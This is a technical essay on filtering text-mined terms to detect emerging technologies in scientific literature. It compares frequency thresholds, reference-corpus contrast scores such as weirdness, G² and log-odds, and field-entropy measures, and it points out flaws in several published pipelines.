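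In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) measure the novelty of 75 million papers by the new words and phrases each introduces, excluding only terms that never appear in a second paper. They criticise Cheng and colleagues (2023) for requiring 120 appearances, because only 1.6% of new noun phrases are ever reused that often.

| Method | Floor | Delay if papers double every six months |
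|---|---|---|
| Arts and colleagues | 2 papers | 6 months |
| Sternfeld and colleagues | 5 papers with heavy use of the word | 14 months |
| Gu and Krenn, longer phrases | 6 papers | 16 months |
| Gu and Krenn, two-word phrases | 9 papers | 19 months |
| Süzen and colleagues | 11 abstracts | 21 months |
| Cheng and colleagues | 120 appearances | about 41 months |

These methods have different purposes, so the longest delay is not necessarily a mistake. Someone studying how ideas spread can wait for 120 appearances, but a horizon scanner usually can't. The threshold also affects how many emerging topics a scan finds, and *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) criticises an earlier method for this dependence. Emergence scores often add their own minimum counts, which can lengthen the delay further.

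### Selection by hindsight

Sternfeld and colleagues use a control corpus that ends in December 2023 to choose terms for a study of trends from 2018 to 2024. Suppose 100 new words each appear in two papers in 2018, and ten of them reach five papers by the end of 2023. The filter deletes the other 90 from the whole dataset, including the 2018 papers. An analyst who then checks how many of the new words from 2018 took off will find that all ten remaining words did. Someone scanning for new technologies in 2018 would have had 100 candidates and no way of knowing which ten would take off.

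At the other end of the period, the filter can delete words that are too new. The code-search tool RepoRift dates from 2024, so its name almost certainly appears in no paper in the control corpus, and the software would delete any triple with "RepoRift" as its subject. "ChatGPT" passed because papers had a year to mention it before the control corpus ended. It would have failed if the corpus had stopped in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release.

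The bias is probably modest in this study, since so many phrases meet the threshold because of a single common word. It could be larger when the threshold applies to whole phrases. Gu and Krenn built their list of concepts from preprints up to February 2023, then tested their predictions on the years from 2016 to 2022. A phrase coined in 2020 is on that list only if at least six preprints had used it by early 2023, so nobody could have drawn up the same list in 2019. This could raise or lower their measured accuracy, because the threshold also excludes obscure concepts whose failure would have been easy to predict.

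Arts and colleagues call this problem "success bias" and argue that a measure of novelty should use only work available when a paper came out. Their own two-paper minimum breaks this rule slightly, because whether a phrase appears in a second paper depends on what is published later. They also point out that software can introduce hindsight. AutoPhrase, the extractor that Cheng and colleagues used, learned partly from later text, including Wikipedia. SPECTER, the language model for scientific papers that Sternfeld and colleagues use to select their key terms, also learned partly from later text.

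### Rolling corpora, relative floors and author teams

A rolling control corpus keeps hindsight out of the counts. For each month, the software counts only papers published up to that month, and a word enters the analysis on the date it reaches the frequency threshold. Words that reach five papers in 2018 and then fall out of use stay in the record as failures, and words coined in 2024 can enter in 2024. Analysts can look up a word's earlier papers to trace its origin, as long as they don't count the months before it reached the threshold as detections.

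This requires keeping the counts of words below the floor, because a word whose count is deleted in March cannot build up to five papers in June. The storage is manageable. Lu and colleagues had 1.67 billion distinct five-word sequences, more than their software could hold in one table, so they split the corpus into 20 sections and applied the floor only after adding up the counts. Scanners could likewise keep a separate count for each month and apply the floor to the total.

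Older text can also help establish which terms are new. *Will This Idea Spread Beyond Academia?* (2020) collects concepts from 1900 onwards but treats as new only those that first appear after 1995, once new concepts are arriving at a steady rate. Arts and colleagues use publications up to 1900 as their baseline.

A floor set relative to the size of the field can shorten the delay in small fields, but neither a rolling corpus nor a baseline does. If the floor is one paper in 10,000, a term needs two papers in a field of 20,000 papers and 20 in a field of 200,000. A term that starts with one paper and doubles its count every six months reaches the floor after six months in the small field and 26 months in the large one.

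A fixed floor becomes more lenient as the literature grows. The National Library of Medicine's *The MEDLINE N-gram Set 2025* (2025) uses the same floor of 30 as the 2014 edition. Between the two editions, the corpus grew from 2.6 billion words to 5.7 billion, and the number of distinct words that pass rose from 804,382 to 1,441,038. Some of the new entries will be real terms, but errors also accumulate as a corpus grows, which is the main argument for raising the floor with it.

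Percentage thresholds can easily be too high, however. Smetana and Khazanovich found that most author keywords in two decades of PNAS engineering papers appeared in less than 1% of the articles. "Machine learning" reached only 1.5% and did not become prominent until the last four years of the period.

Another relative method ranks terms by growth. *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics* (2021) describes work by Ohniwa, Hibino and Takeyasu, who selected the 5% of medical subject headings that grew fastest each year. For a heading with *n* uses in year *t*, as Rotolo and colleagues explain, the growth rate is

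(*n*ₜ + *n*ₜ₊₁ + *n*ₜ₊₂) / (*n*ₜ₋₁ + *n*ₜ + *n*ₜ₊₁ + *n*ₜ₊₂)

The formula needs counts from the two years after *t*, so it has a built-in delay of two years. It also selects old topics that have come back into fashion.

Counting author teams instead of papers gives better evidence from fewer documents. Three papers from three unconnected groups show that a term has spread, whereas five papers from one laboratory may only show that the laboratory keeps using a term it coined. A threshold of five papers would keep the single-laboratory term and drop the one that has spread. If the number of teams doubles every six months, a term reaches three teams in under ten months, compared with 14 months for five papers. In 2011, Guo, Weingart and Börner used growth in the number of new authors as a sign of emergence, and Carley and colleagues later included a term's community in their indicator.

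To count teams, software has to distinguish authors who share a name and decide when two groups are independent. Misspellings can also spread between teams. Süzen and colleagues found "gausian" in three abstracts, so if each came from a different team, a minimum of three teams might not exclude it.

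## Removing words that are common in general books

A frequency threshold removes rare terms but keeps words like "method" and "result", which appear in thousands of papers and don't name a technology. To remove these, most pipelines compare scientific text with general-language text such as books, called a reference corpus. A word's corpus contrast is a score for how much more common it is in the scientific text. High scores suggest technical vocabulary, but surnames and typing errors can also score high because they are missing from the books.

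### The weirdness ratio

Researchers in the computing department of the University of Surrey developed an early version of the score to find specialist terms. Ahmad, Gillam and Tostevin, in *University of Surrey Participation in TREC 8*, call it "weirdness", a word the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski used for the language of South Sea shamans, which was full of names of spirits. If a word has *k*₁ uses in *n*₁ words of specialist text and *k*₂ uses in *n*₂ words of general text, then

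weirdness = (*k*₁ / *n*₁) / (*k*₂ / *n*₂)

A word that is equally common in the specialist and general texts has a weirdness of 1. Ahmad and colleagues compared 256 million words, mostly of financial, political and government text, with the British National Corpus (BNC), 100 million words of general British English. "Government" scored 2.4, "market" 4.6 and "dollars" 42.5. The singular "dollar" scored only 5.9, so the plural is a sign of specialist writing. A pipeline that first reduces nouns to their base forms, as Sternfeld's does, would give both forms a single score of 22.5 and lose this clue.

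The ratio is unreliable for short texts. Ahmad and colleagues also applied it to search requests, including a 44-word description of documents about supercritical fluids. "Supercritical" scored 236,000, but "achieved" scored 276 just from being used once. Any word in a 200-word abstract would get a similar boost, so it is better to calculate weirdness for a whole corpus than for one abstract at a time.

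### Log-likelihood and log-odds

Even in a large corpus, a ratio doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A word used 40 times in the abstracts and once in general books has the same weirdness as a word used 4,000 times in the abstracts and 100 times in the books. Statistical tests account for the size of the counts, but many assume that counts follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for rare words.

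Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, shows how large the normal approximation's error can be for rare words. If a word should occur 0.1 times on average in a 100-word sample, the true chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5%, but the approximation gives 0.2%. An ordinary coincidence therefore looks about 40 times less likely than it is. Nearly all technical jargon is rarer than one word in 50,000, so the error affects the words horizon scanners care about.

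Dunning's alternative is a log-likelihood test. It compares how well the counts fit two explanations, one in which the word has a different rate in each corpus and one in which it has the same rate in both:

*G*² = 2 [ln *L*(*p*₁, *k*₁, *n*₁) + ln *L*(*p*₂, *k*₂, *n*₂) − ln *L*(*p*, *k*₁, *n*₁) − ln *L*(*p*, *k*₂, *n*₂)]

where *L*(*p*, *k*, *n*) = *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The separate rates are *p*₁ = *k*₁/*n*₁ and *p*₂ = *k*₂/*n*₂, and the shared rate is *p* = (*k*₁ + *k*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂). By convention, a *G*² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

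A third measure comes from political science. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, wanted to find the words that distinguish groups of speakers in the US Senate, such as the two parties. They compare the odds of a word, which are its uses divided by the uses of all other words. To keep small counts from producing extreme results, they add a prior, a number of imaginary uses *α*, to the word's count in each corpus. With *A* as the sum of these additions over the whole vocabulary, the difference in log-odds is

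*δ* = ln [(*k*₁ + *α*) / (*n*₁ + *A* − *k*₁ − *α*)] − ln [(*k*₂ + *α*) / (*n*₂ + *A* − *k*₂ − *α*)]

Dividing *δ* by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

*z* = *δ* / √[1/(*k*₁ + *α*) + 1/(*k*₂ + *α*)]

The prior can be the same for every word or proportional to the word's frequency in some larger body of text.

The table below shows the three measures for invented counts from a million words of papers and a million words of books. The prior is one use for each of 50,000 distinct words.

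| Word | Papers | Books | Weirdness | *G*² | Log-odds *δ* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| result | 1,200 | 300 | 4 | 579 | 1.4 | 21.5 |
| nanotube | 40 | 1 | 40 | 47 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| nanotbue | 2 | 0 | infinite | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.95 |

Weirdness ranks the misspelling first. *G*² and *z* correctly discount the misspelling because it could be an accident, but they rank "result" far above "nanotube" because there is much more evidence about "result". Only the log-odds rank "nanotube" first.

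A horizon scanner can therefore use *z* to discard words whose contrast may be due to chance, then rank the rest by *δ*. The topica software guide *Distinguishing words* uses a *z* of 1.96 as the cut-off for significance at 95%. "Nanotube", with 40 uses, passes easily, but a term with three uses in the papers and none in the books would have a *z* of only 1.2. The cut-off therefore acts as a frequency threshold and adds to the delay that explicit thresholds cause.

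Kilgarriff, in *Simple maths for keywords*, rejects significance tests for this purpose. They test whether words are distributed at random, and we already know that they aren't. In a large enough corpus, almost any difference in wording becomes significant. For example, multiplying all the counts in the table by ten would multiply *G*² by ten but leave the weirdness unchanged. This is a good argument against ranking words by significance, but a less convincing one against using a test to filter out rare words whose frequencies differ only by chance.

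Kilgarriff's own method adds a constant *N* to both frequencies, measured in uses per million words, before dividing. *N* determines which words come first. In the invented example, "nanotube" scores 20.5 and "result" 4.0 when *N* = 1, but they score 1.4 and 3.3 when *N* = 100. Kilgarriff made 100 the default in Sketch Engine, a tool popular with dictionary publishers, who have more use for common words. A much lower value is better for finding new technologies.

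### The volcano plot of Würsch and colleagues

Würsch and colleagues built a noun extractor for computer-science preprints that compares each compound noun's frequency in arXiv papers with its frequency in BookCorpus, a collection of free e-books, mostly self-published fiction. The ratio of the two frequencies is called the fold change, and it is the same idea as weirdness. The extractor also computes a p-value with a t-test, and it keeps only terms with both a large fold change and a small p-value. A chart of these two values is called a volcano plot because of the shape the points often form. Biologists use volcano plots to find genes that are more active in one set of samples than in another.

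The t-test is the weak part. For a term with *x*₁ uses in arXiv, the formula is

*t* = (*x*₁ − *m*) / (*s* / √*n*), with max(0, *n* − 1) degrees of freedom

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the term's counts across the corpora, weighted by corpus size. Würsch and colleagues set *n* to the term's smallest count in any corpus. In an ordinary t-test, *n* would be the number of observations, which is two here, one for each corpus.

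With two corpora, this has an odd result. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the corpora's shares of all the words, then

*x*₁ − *m* = *w*₂(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *s* = √(*w*₁*w*₂) |*x*₁ − *x*₂|

The difference between the counts cancels out, so for any term with more uses in arXiv than in the books,

*t* = √(*n* *w*₂ / *w*₁)

The test no longer measures how different the two counts are. In the invented example, "result" has *n* = 300 and the corpora are the same size, so *t* is 17.3. A word with 301 uses in papers and 300 in books would get the same value. "Nanotube" has *n* = 1, so it has zero degrees of freedom, for which the t-distribution is undefined. The same is true of every term absent from the books, as most new technologies would be. Würsch and colleagues do not explain how they handle such terms.

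A sound test needs repeated observations. One could divide the papers into 20 batches and the books into another 20, then check whether the term's frequency differs more between papers and books than among batches of the same kind. Dunning's test and the log-odds z-score work with only two corpora, but both treat each word as an independent draw.

The fold change does not depend on the t-test, and it may be why the filtered nouns clustered by subject. But it also keeps many nouns only because they are absent from novels. Würsch and colleagues list the five filtered nouns that appeared closest to "neural language model" in each half-year. For the second half of 2020, these were "weird yankovic", "21st nordic conference", "parallel effort", "xinyu dai" and "base lstm language model". Only the last is a technology. Most of the nouns in these lists could have got their scores from a single passage,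 so a stricter minimum count would remove many of them.

### Infinite scores in Sternfeld's filter

Sternfeld and colleagues count documents instead of words. Let *f* be the number of papers, out of *N*ₚ in the control corpus, that use a word at least three times per page, and let *b* be the number of Project Gutenberg books, out of *N*_b, that do the same. The word's score is

*s* = log(*f* / *N*ₚ) − log(*b* / *N*_b) if *b* > 0, and *s* = ∞ if *b* = 0

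The software keeps a triple if at least one word "from the subject and object" has a score in the top 10%. This seems to mean one word from each, since the filter deleted "example; improve; translation" solely because of "example". It kept "transformer; rely; attention mechanisms" from the same paper. The team set the 10% cut-off empirically but did not publish the evidence for it, although it did so for some of its other thresholds.

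Counting documents prevents one long text from dominating, which is a problem Kilgarriff calls burstiness. The infinite score is harder to defend. It depends only on the books, so a word gets it even if no paper uses the word heavily. Suppose there are 50,000 papers and 50,000 books, with the following invented counts of heavy use:

| Word | Papers | Books | Original score | Score after adding one |
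|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | 2,000 | 1 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| example | 500 | 20 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| langauge | 0 | 0 | ∞ | 0 |

A single handbook on electrical transformers is enough to put "transformer" below a typing error. The right-hand column shows the repair, which is to add one to both counts:

*s* = log[(*f* + 1) / *N*ₚ] − log[(*b* + 1) / *N*_b]

The score for "transformer" barely changes, while the score for "langauge" drops to zero. If the two collections differ in size, the amounts added should be proportional to their sizes. Otherwise, with twice as many books as papers, a word absent from both would score log 2 instead of zero.

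The earlier frequency filter reduces the problem by removing many rare words, but a rare word can still get through as part of a phrase. In "langauge example", "example" passes the frequency filter and "langauge" passes the book filter, so the phrase is kept, though the book filter would have removed it if it were spelled correctly.

The Surrey group had met the same problem in a corpus of 404 nanoscience articles. Gillam, Tariq and Ahmad (2011), in *Terminology and the construction of ontology*, found that 10,231 of the corpus's 26,861 distinct words (38%) did not occur in the BNC and so had infinite weirdness. These words included both typing errors and new scientific words. "Nanotube" occurs twice in the BNC, so it had a finite score and ranked below all of them.

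Gillam and colleagues repaired the ratio by adding one to the BNC count:

weirdness = *k*₁*n*₂ / [(1 + *k*₂)*n*₁]

| Word | Uses in articles | Uses in BNC | Original weirdness | Repaired weirdness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanowires | 619 | 0 | infinite | 61,225 |
| nanotube | 969 | 2 | 47,922 | 31,948 |
| nanorods | 159 | 0 | infinite | 15,727 |

On the repaired scale, a typing error that occurs once scores only 99. Gillam and colleagues then kept only words whose frequency and weirdness were both at least one standard deviation above average. 19 words passed, including "nanotube", "nanotubes" and "nanoparticles". The list is short enough to read, but a word that appears in only a few articles would have little chance of being included.

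The 38% figure also suggests a problem with Sternfeld's 10% cut-off. If more than a tenth of the words have infinite scores, they fill the entire top 10%. The cut-off then excludes every word with a finite score, and it cannot rank the words with infinite scores against one another.

The three-per-page rule makes this more likely. If a book has 300 words on a page, three uses per page amount to 1% of the text. Ahmad and colleagues found that the ten most common words in the BNC each make up about 2.1% of it, and the next ten 0.7% each. Apart from words like "the" and "of", few words would reach 1% of a whole book unless they named its main character or its subject. If the team applied the rule as written, a word could appear in every Gutenberg book and still have a count of zero. A better filter would count every book that contains the word and add one to the total.

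### Which books to compare with

Project Gutenberg consists mostly of books whose American copyright has expired, generally those published before about 1930. "Website", "software" and "video" look highly technical compared with the vocabulary of these books. "Computer" does occur in them, but usually means a person who does calculations. The filter therefore can't remove modern everyday words, so later steps have to.

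BookCorpus has more recent vocabulary but is very different from scientific writing. Kilgarriff points out that two corpora usually differ in several ways at once, so a list of the words that distinguish them may reflect a difference nobody was interested in. Comparing papers with novels picks out words typical of academic style as well as technology terms. This may be why phrases such as "meaningful gap" and "substantial undertaking" passed the filter used by Würsch and colleagues.

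Google Books is far larger. Its 2012 edition covers about 8 million books and has half a trillion words in English alone. That makes it attractive for phrases, since smaller collections often lack even ordinary ones. But much of it came from university libraries, and it includes a growing share of scientific text. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2017), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, illustrate this with the capitalised word "Figure", typical of captions and references to charts. It became more common than the lower-case "figure" in the 1960s.

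Including scientific books in the reference corpus lowers the weirdness scores of technical terms. Suppose a term appears 50 times per million words in papers, 0.1 times in general books and 20 times in scientific books. Its weirdness is 500 against general books alone. If scientific books make up a tenth of the reference corpus, the term's average frequency there rises to 2.09 per million and its weirdness falls to 24. The score falls further as the scientific share grows over time, so it can decline even when the term's use in every kind of book stays the same.

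Pechenick and colleagues found that only the 2012 edition of the English fiction set was largely free of this problem, but using it brings back the mismatch between papers and novels. They also note that the collection holds roughly one copy of each book, however many people read it, so a prolific author can make a phrase look common.

Removing words that are common in recent books can also remove the names of technologies that succeeded. An analyst who tests a method on papers from 2005 but compares them with books up to 2019 may remove "smartphone", because it was an everyday word by 2019. Using Gutenberg's older books helps avoid this, since a book from 1920 can't contain the name of a technology from 2010 except by coincidence. Frequency thresholds can introduce the opposite bias, in favor of technologies that succeeded.

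For most technical words, the risk is small, at least in the first few years. In *Anatomy of scientific evolution*, Yun, Kim and Jeong (2014) used Google Books to measure how long scientific words take to reach one use per 10 million words, roughly the frequency of a typical dictionary entry. "Biofuel" took 58 years and "toxicologist" took 166. These are deliberately slow examples, though, and "nanotechnology" rose much faster.

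The safest reference corpus is probably a mixture of recent fiction, news and general non-fiction that ends before the period of the scan. If each text has a date, the analyst can move the end point forward each year, as with a rolling control corpus. Scoring terms against two reference corpora also helps, because a word that looks technical beside old novels but not beside recent news is more likely to be modern than scientific.

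### Ordinary words with technical meanings

Corpus contrast works well for newly coined words such as "nanotube", but badly for existing words that researchers have given a technical meaning, such as "transformer" (a type of neural network), "attention" (that network's mechanism for weighing different parts of its input) and "agent" (software that acts on a user's behalf).

Suppose "attention" appears 200 times per million words in books and 600 times per million words in papers, where 100 of the uses are ordinary and 500 are technical. Its weirdness is 600/200 = 3, which is lower than that of "result" in the earlier example, even though five-sixths of its uses in papers are technical.

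Removing a list of common words can also remove important terms in a field. Ahmad and colleagues took the words of the *Financial Times* and removed the 2,000 most common words in the British National Corpus. "Dividend", "equity" and "inflation" remained near the top of the list, but "shares", "bank" and "interest" disappeared, although all three are central to finance.

Sternfeld's filter kept "transformer" and "attention mechanisms", perhaps because so few books use any content word three times per page. Counting every book that contains a word would fix that flaw but make the filter more likely to remove technical terms that also have everyday senses, since "attention" must occur in most of Gutenberg's novels. The filter therefore needs both a better count of books and a way to separate a word's senses.

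Compound terms are the simplest way to separate a word's technical uses from its everyday ones. The Surrey group observed that "virus" mostly occurs in specialist texts as part of a longer name, such as "AIDS virus". Similarly, "attention" is common in novels but "attention mechanism" is not. If the phrase has 50 uses per million words in papers and 0.1 in books, its weirdness (the ratio of the two frequencies) is 500, compared with 3 for "attention" alone.

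Würsch and colleagues' approach benefits from this because it scores whole compound nouns. The nouns they found close to "attention" included "lstm attention mechanism" in late 2017 and "standard multi-head attention" in late 2020. Kalyani and colleagues likewise check two-word phrases against older general text when they select technology phrases from patents. Sternfeld's filter scores each word separately, so it doesn't account for "attention mechanism" being rarer in books than either of its parts.

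Most sequences of three or four words, however, are absent from any modest collection of books, whether or not they are technical. "Previous segmentation decision", for example, passed the volcano filter alongside genuine names. Absence from books is therefore weaker evidence for longer phrases, and scanners need a larger reference corpus or a stronger prior for them. Authors also shorten names once their readers know them, so a count of "transformer model" will miss papers that just say "transformer" and may level off while the technology is still spreading.

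Another option is to restrict the corpus to one field. Würsch and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a large index of research, mixed so many unrelated papers into its "Transformer" category that the trend was useless. They used only computer-science preprints, where "transformer" rarely means the electrical device. This removes the competing technical sense but doesn't change how often the word appears in general books. Yun and colleagues instead tried to exclude words with several meanings. That is reasonable when measuring how scientific words spread, but a horizon scanner who did the same would miss the transformer.

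Research on how words change meaning offers a more direct solution. In 2016 William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky gave each word a separate vector for each decade of several historical collections, including Google Books. Each decade's vectors have an arbitrary orientation, so the researchers rotated them into alignment before comparing decades. They measured the change in a word's meaning as one minus the cosine of the angle between its vectors from two periods.

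The method recovered known shifts in meaning, such as "broadcast" changing from sowing seeds to transmitting programmes. Applied to scientific abstracts, it should show "transformer" moving away from "voltage" and "winding" and towards "encoder" and "language model". A scanner could then keep any word with either a high corpus contrast or a large recent change in meaning. The second condition does not depend on how common the word is in books.

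This would probably detect a new sense later than a compound term would. A single vector averages all the uses of a word, so it changes little while the new sense makes up a small share of them. A reliable vector also requires many examples from each period. Language models can give each occurrence its own vector based on the surrounding sentence, so the analyst can look for a new cluster of uses. But Würsch and colleagues warn that embeddings are trained at a fixed time and may fail to separate meanings that have since diverged. The training data is least likely to include the newest senses.

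## Removing words that are used in every field

A comparison with general books leaves in words such as "methodology", "dataset" and "baseline", which novelists rarely use but scientists use often. These words appear in every field, whereas the name of a new technology usually appears in only a few. Some pipelines therefore calculate each term's field entropy, which measures how evenly the term is spread across research fields, and remove the terms with the highest values.

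General words can also create misleading links between subfields. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), which maps long-neglected papers by the terms they share, gives the example of "principle". If the analyst leaves it in, the map may link supergravity with crystal structure, because authors in both subfields use the word often. Sternfeld and colleagues look for converging technologies, so such a word could create a false convergence in their graph.

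### Entropy over five fields

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. Here, it measures how uncertain the field of a randomly chosen paper is, given that the paper contains a certain term. With five fields, entropy is zero if every paper containing the term is in computing, and highest if the papers are divided equally among the five.

Let *q*_c be the fraction of the term's papers that belong to field *c*, so that the fractions add up to one. Learning that the paper belongs to field *c* carries a surprise of ln(1/*q*_c), which is zero for a certain outcome and large for an unlikely one. Entropy is the average surprise:

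*H* = ∑ *q*_c ln(1/*q*_c)

Fields without any of the papers add nothing to the sum. With invented figures for three terms:

| Term | Computing | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Economics | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| methodology | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.61 |
| neural network | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.78 |
| type inference | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of fields, here ln 5 = 1.61. Raising *e* to the power of a word's entropy gives the number of fields that would produce the same entropy if the word were used equally in each. This number is 5 for "methodology", 2.2 for "neural network" and 1 for "type inference".

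### The error in Sternfeld's formula

Sternfeld and colleagues give "methodology" and "lab" as examples of words that say little about a paper's field. Their formula looks almost the same as Shannon's:

score = ∑ *p*_c ln(1/*p*_c)

But *p*_c is the share of all papers in arXiv category *c* that contain the term. These shares don't add up to one, so the formula does not give the entropy of the term's distribution over fields. The table compares the formula's result with the entropy after normalisation, which divides each share by the sum of the shares.

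| Invented term | Papers that contain it | Score as printed | Entropy after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare general phrase | 0.1% in each of five fields | 0.035 | 1.61 |
| Common general word | 10% in each of five fields | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Near-universal word | 99% in each of five fields | 0.050 | 1.61 |
| New technology | 0.1% in one field | 0.007 | 0 |
| Established technology | 30% in one field | 0.36 | 0 |

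The established technology occurs in only one field, but its printed score is ten times higher than that of the rare phrase, which occurs in all five. Any cut-off that removes the rare phrase therefore also removes the technology.

A little algebra shows why. If *S* is the sum of the shares and *H* is the true entropy, then

score = *S* × (*H* + ln(1/*S*))

The score includes the true entropy, *H*, but multiplies it by *S*, which measures how common the term is. arXiv has about 150 categories, so *H* can range only from zero to about 5, while *S* can easily differ by a factor of a thousand between two terms. For most terms, the score therefore mainly measures frequency. If a technology grows from 0.1% to 30% of the papers in one field, its score rises fiftyfold even if it hasn't spread to other fields, so the filter becomes more likely to delete it as it becomes more common.

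The formula also fails for the most common words. The quantity *p* ln(1/*p*) peaks when *p* is about 37% and falls back to zero at 100%, which is why the near-universal word scores so low.

Sternfeld and colleagues do not report a cut-off for this filter or specify which papers supply the shares. They list eight triples from one paper, and the entropy filter removed three of them because of "works", "model" and "average improvement". These deletions are sensible, but common general words can score highly on either version of the formula, so one can't tell from these examples whether the software normalises the shares. Anyone repeating the study would have to guess the cut-off, which papers to use and whether to normalise.

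### The corrected version

Van Eck, Waltman and colleagues had already used the correct form in *Automatic Term Identification for Bibliometric Mapping* (2008). For each topic, they divide the fraction of a phrase's uses that fall in that topic by the topic's fraction of all uses. They then rescale the results to add up to one and calculate the entropy.

Dividing a word's count in each field by the number of papers in that field keeps differences in field size from distorting the word's entropy. Suppose a general word appears in 1% of the papers in each of two fields, one with 10,000 papers and the other with 1,000. The raw counts are 100 and 10, which give an entropy of 0.30 and make the word look concentrated in the larger field. After the division, both values are 1%, and the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two fields.

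Van Eck and colleagues tested the entropy method on 7,492 abstracts from 15 operations research journals. They used software to infer ten topics from the abstracts instead of relying on fixed categories. Two of the researchers judged which phrases in a random sample of 250 were real terms, and the entropy method identified these much better than frequency did. At almost every level of recall, selecting the most frequent phrases was less precise than choosing at random, because so many common phrases are general.

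The method still kept some general words. It tied 831 of the 2,459 phrases to a single topic each, the best possible score, and the team put these on a map of the field. Five experts, all from the university where two of the authors worked, thought the map showed the field's structure well, but three of them complained about words such as "claim", "conclusion" and "finding". Papers in some kinds of research may use these words much more than others, in which case low entropy reflects a style of writing instead of a subject.

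A term's entropy also depends on how the fields are defined. In *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), which covers about 130,000 computing papers on arXiv, the average paper lists nearly three subject categories. If every paper that uses a term lists the same three categories, the term has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, even if one small community wrote all the papers. Two of the five categories that Sternfeld and colleagues study are called "Machine Learning", one under computer science and one under statistics. Counting each paper only under its primary category avoids double counting, and merging closely related categories prevents one community from looking like several.

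### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Another approach is to compare the term's distribution over fields with that of the whole corpus. If *P* is the term's distribution, *Q* is the corpus's and *M* is the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

*J* = ½ ∑ *P*_c log₂(*P*_c/*M*_c) + ½ ∑ *Q*_c log₂(*Q*_c/*M*_c)

A word's score is 0 when its distribution across fields is identical to the corpus's and 1 when the two distributions have no field in common. A general word should be spread across fields much as the corpus is, so it should score close to 0 even when most of the corpus comes from one field.

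Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, a tool that ranks new arXiv papers for readers, apply this measure to phrases from 148,117 abstracts. They smooth each phrase's distribution with 50 background documents, which in effect adds 50 imaginary papers divided among the categories in the same proportions as the corpus. Smoothing matters most for rare phrases. The following values are for a phrase used in only one of five equally large fields:

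| Papers that contain the phrase | *J* without smoothing | *J* with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

If a phrase appears in only two papers, both in the same field, that is weak evidence of concentration, because a general phrase would produce the same pattern one time in five. Smoothing accounts for this, but entropy alone gives every phrase that appears in a single paper a score of zero, which means complete concentration in one field.

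A new technology also starts with a *J* close to zero, so deleting every phrase with a low *J* would remove it. Chen and colleagues avoid this by multiplying a phrase's score, which depends on its length and the number of abstracts that contain it, by (1 + *J*). This at most doubles the score of a concentrated phrase and leaves the score of an evenly spread one unchanged. At a later stage, however, a phrase must appear in at least 25 abstracts to be kept, and at least half of its abstracts must match one of 16 chosen research directions on language models. This rule suits a map of language-model research, but it would exclude a technique used mainly in other fields.

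### Relevance scores in VOSviewer

Entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence both require someone to assign papers to fields or topics. VOSviewer, a free program for mapping research, uses the company a phrase keeps instead. Van Eck and Waltman (2011), in *Text mining and visualization using VOSviewer*, count how often each noun phrase occurs with every other one, including indirect links through phrases they have in common. They compare this distribution, *P*, with the overall distribution, *Q*, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

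relevance = ∑ *P*_i ln(*P*_i/*Q*_i)

Suppose the phrases in a corpus fall into four equally common groups. A phrase such as "new method" might have a quarter of its links in each group, which gives it a relevance of zero. If "text mining" has 85% of its links in one group and 5% in each of the others, its relevance is 0.80.

The method can find specialised phrases within a single field, where category labels are too broad to help. Van Eck and Waltman applied it to about 10,000 papers in library and information science. They removed phrases that appeared in fewer than 15 papers, then kept the 1,000 most relevant of the remaining 2,101. *A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research* (2021) used a minimum of ten papers and ended up with 7,060 phrases.

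Like any frequency threshold, these minimums delay the detection of new terms, but they are needed because a phrase that appears in only two abstracts has so few neighbours that its links look concentrated by chance. The ranking is also relative, so keeping the top 1,000 phrases can let general ones through if the corpus has few specialised phrases, or remove specialised ones if it has many.

### Technologies that spread to every field

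The main objection to all these filters is that some of the most important technologies end up being used in every field. Economists call them general-purpose technologies. *Position* (2023) sets out four criteria from Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw: the technology is a single recognisable thing, it comes to be widely used across the economy, it has many different uses, and it creates many spillovers. The name of a technology that meets the second and third criteria will probably have high field entropy, just as the word "methodology" does.

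Researchers who study such technologies therefore treat breadth as a good sign. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) measures the generality of AI patents by how widely the patents citing them are spread across technology classes. In *Cosmos 1.0*, Gong, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) rate 23,544 technologies on a "Generality Index" that counts the Wikipedia articles that mention each one. Like Sternfeld's formula, this index does not separate frequency from breadth. A technology mentioned in 1,000 chemistry articles would score as highly as one mentioned in 1,000 articles spread across all subjects.

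Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is an example of a technology that has spread across fields. *Deep learning, deep change?* found that deep learning's share of computing papers on arXiv rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards. The share grew in virtually every computing subject, though most of the papers were still in a few, such as computer vision and machine learning. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) looked beyond computing and found growth across scientific areas, though from very different starting levels. *Oil & Water?* (2024) traced the wider use of AI from 1985 to 2022, when nearly 9% of the papers it classified engaged with AI. This growth was rapid across individual fields and began before ChatGPT's release.

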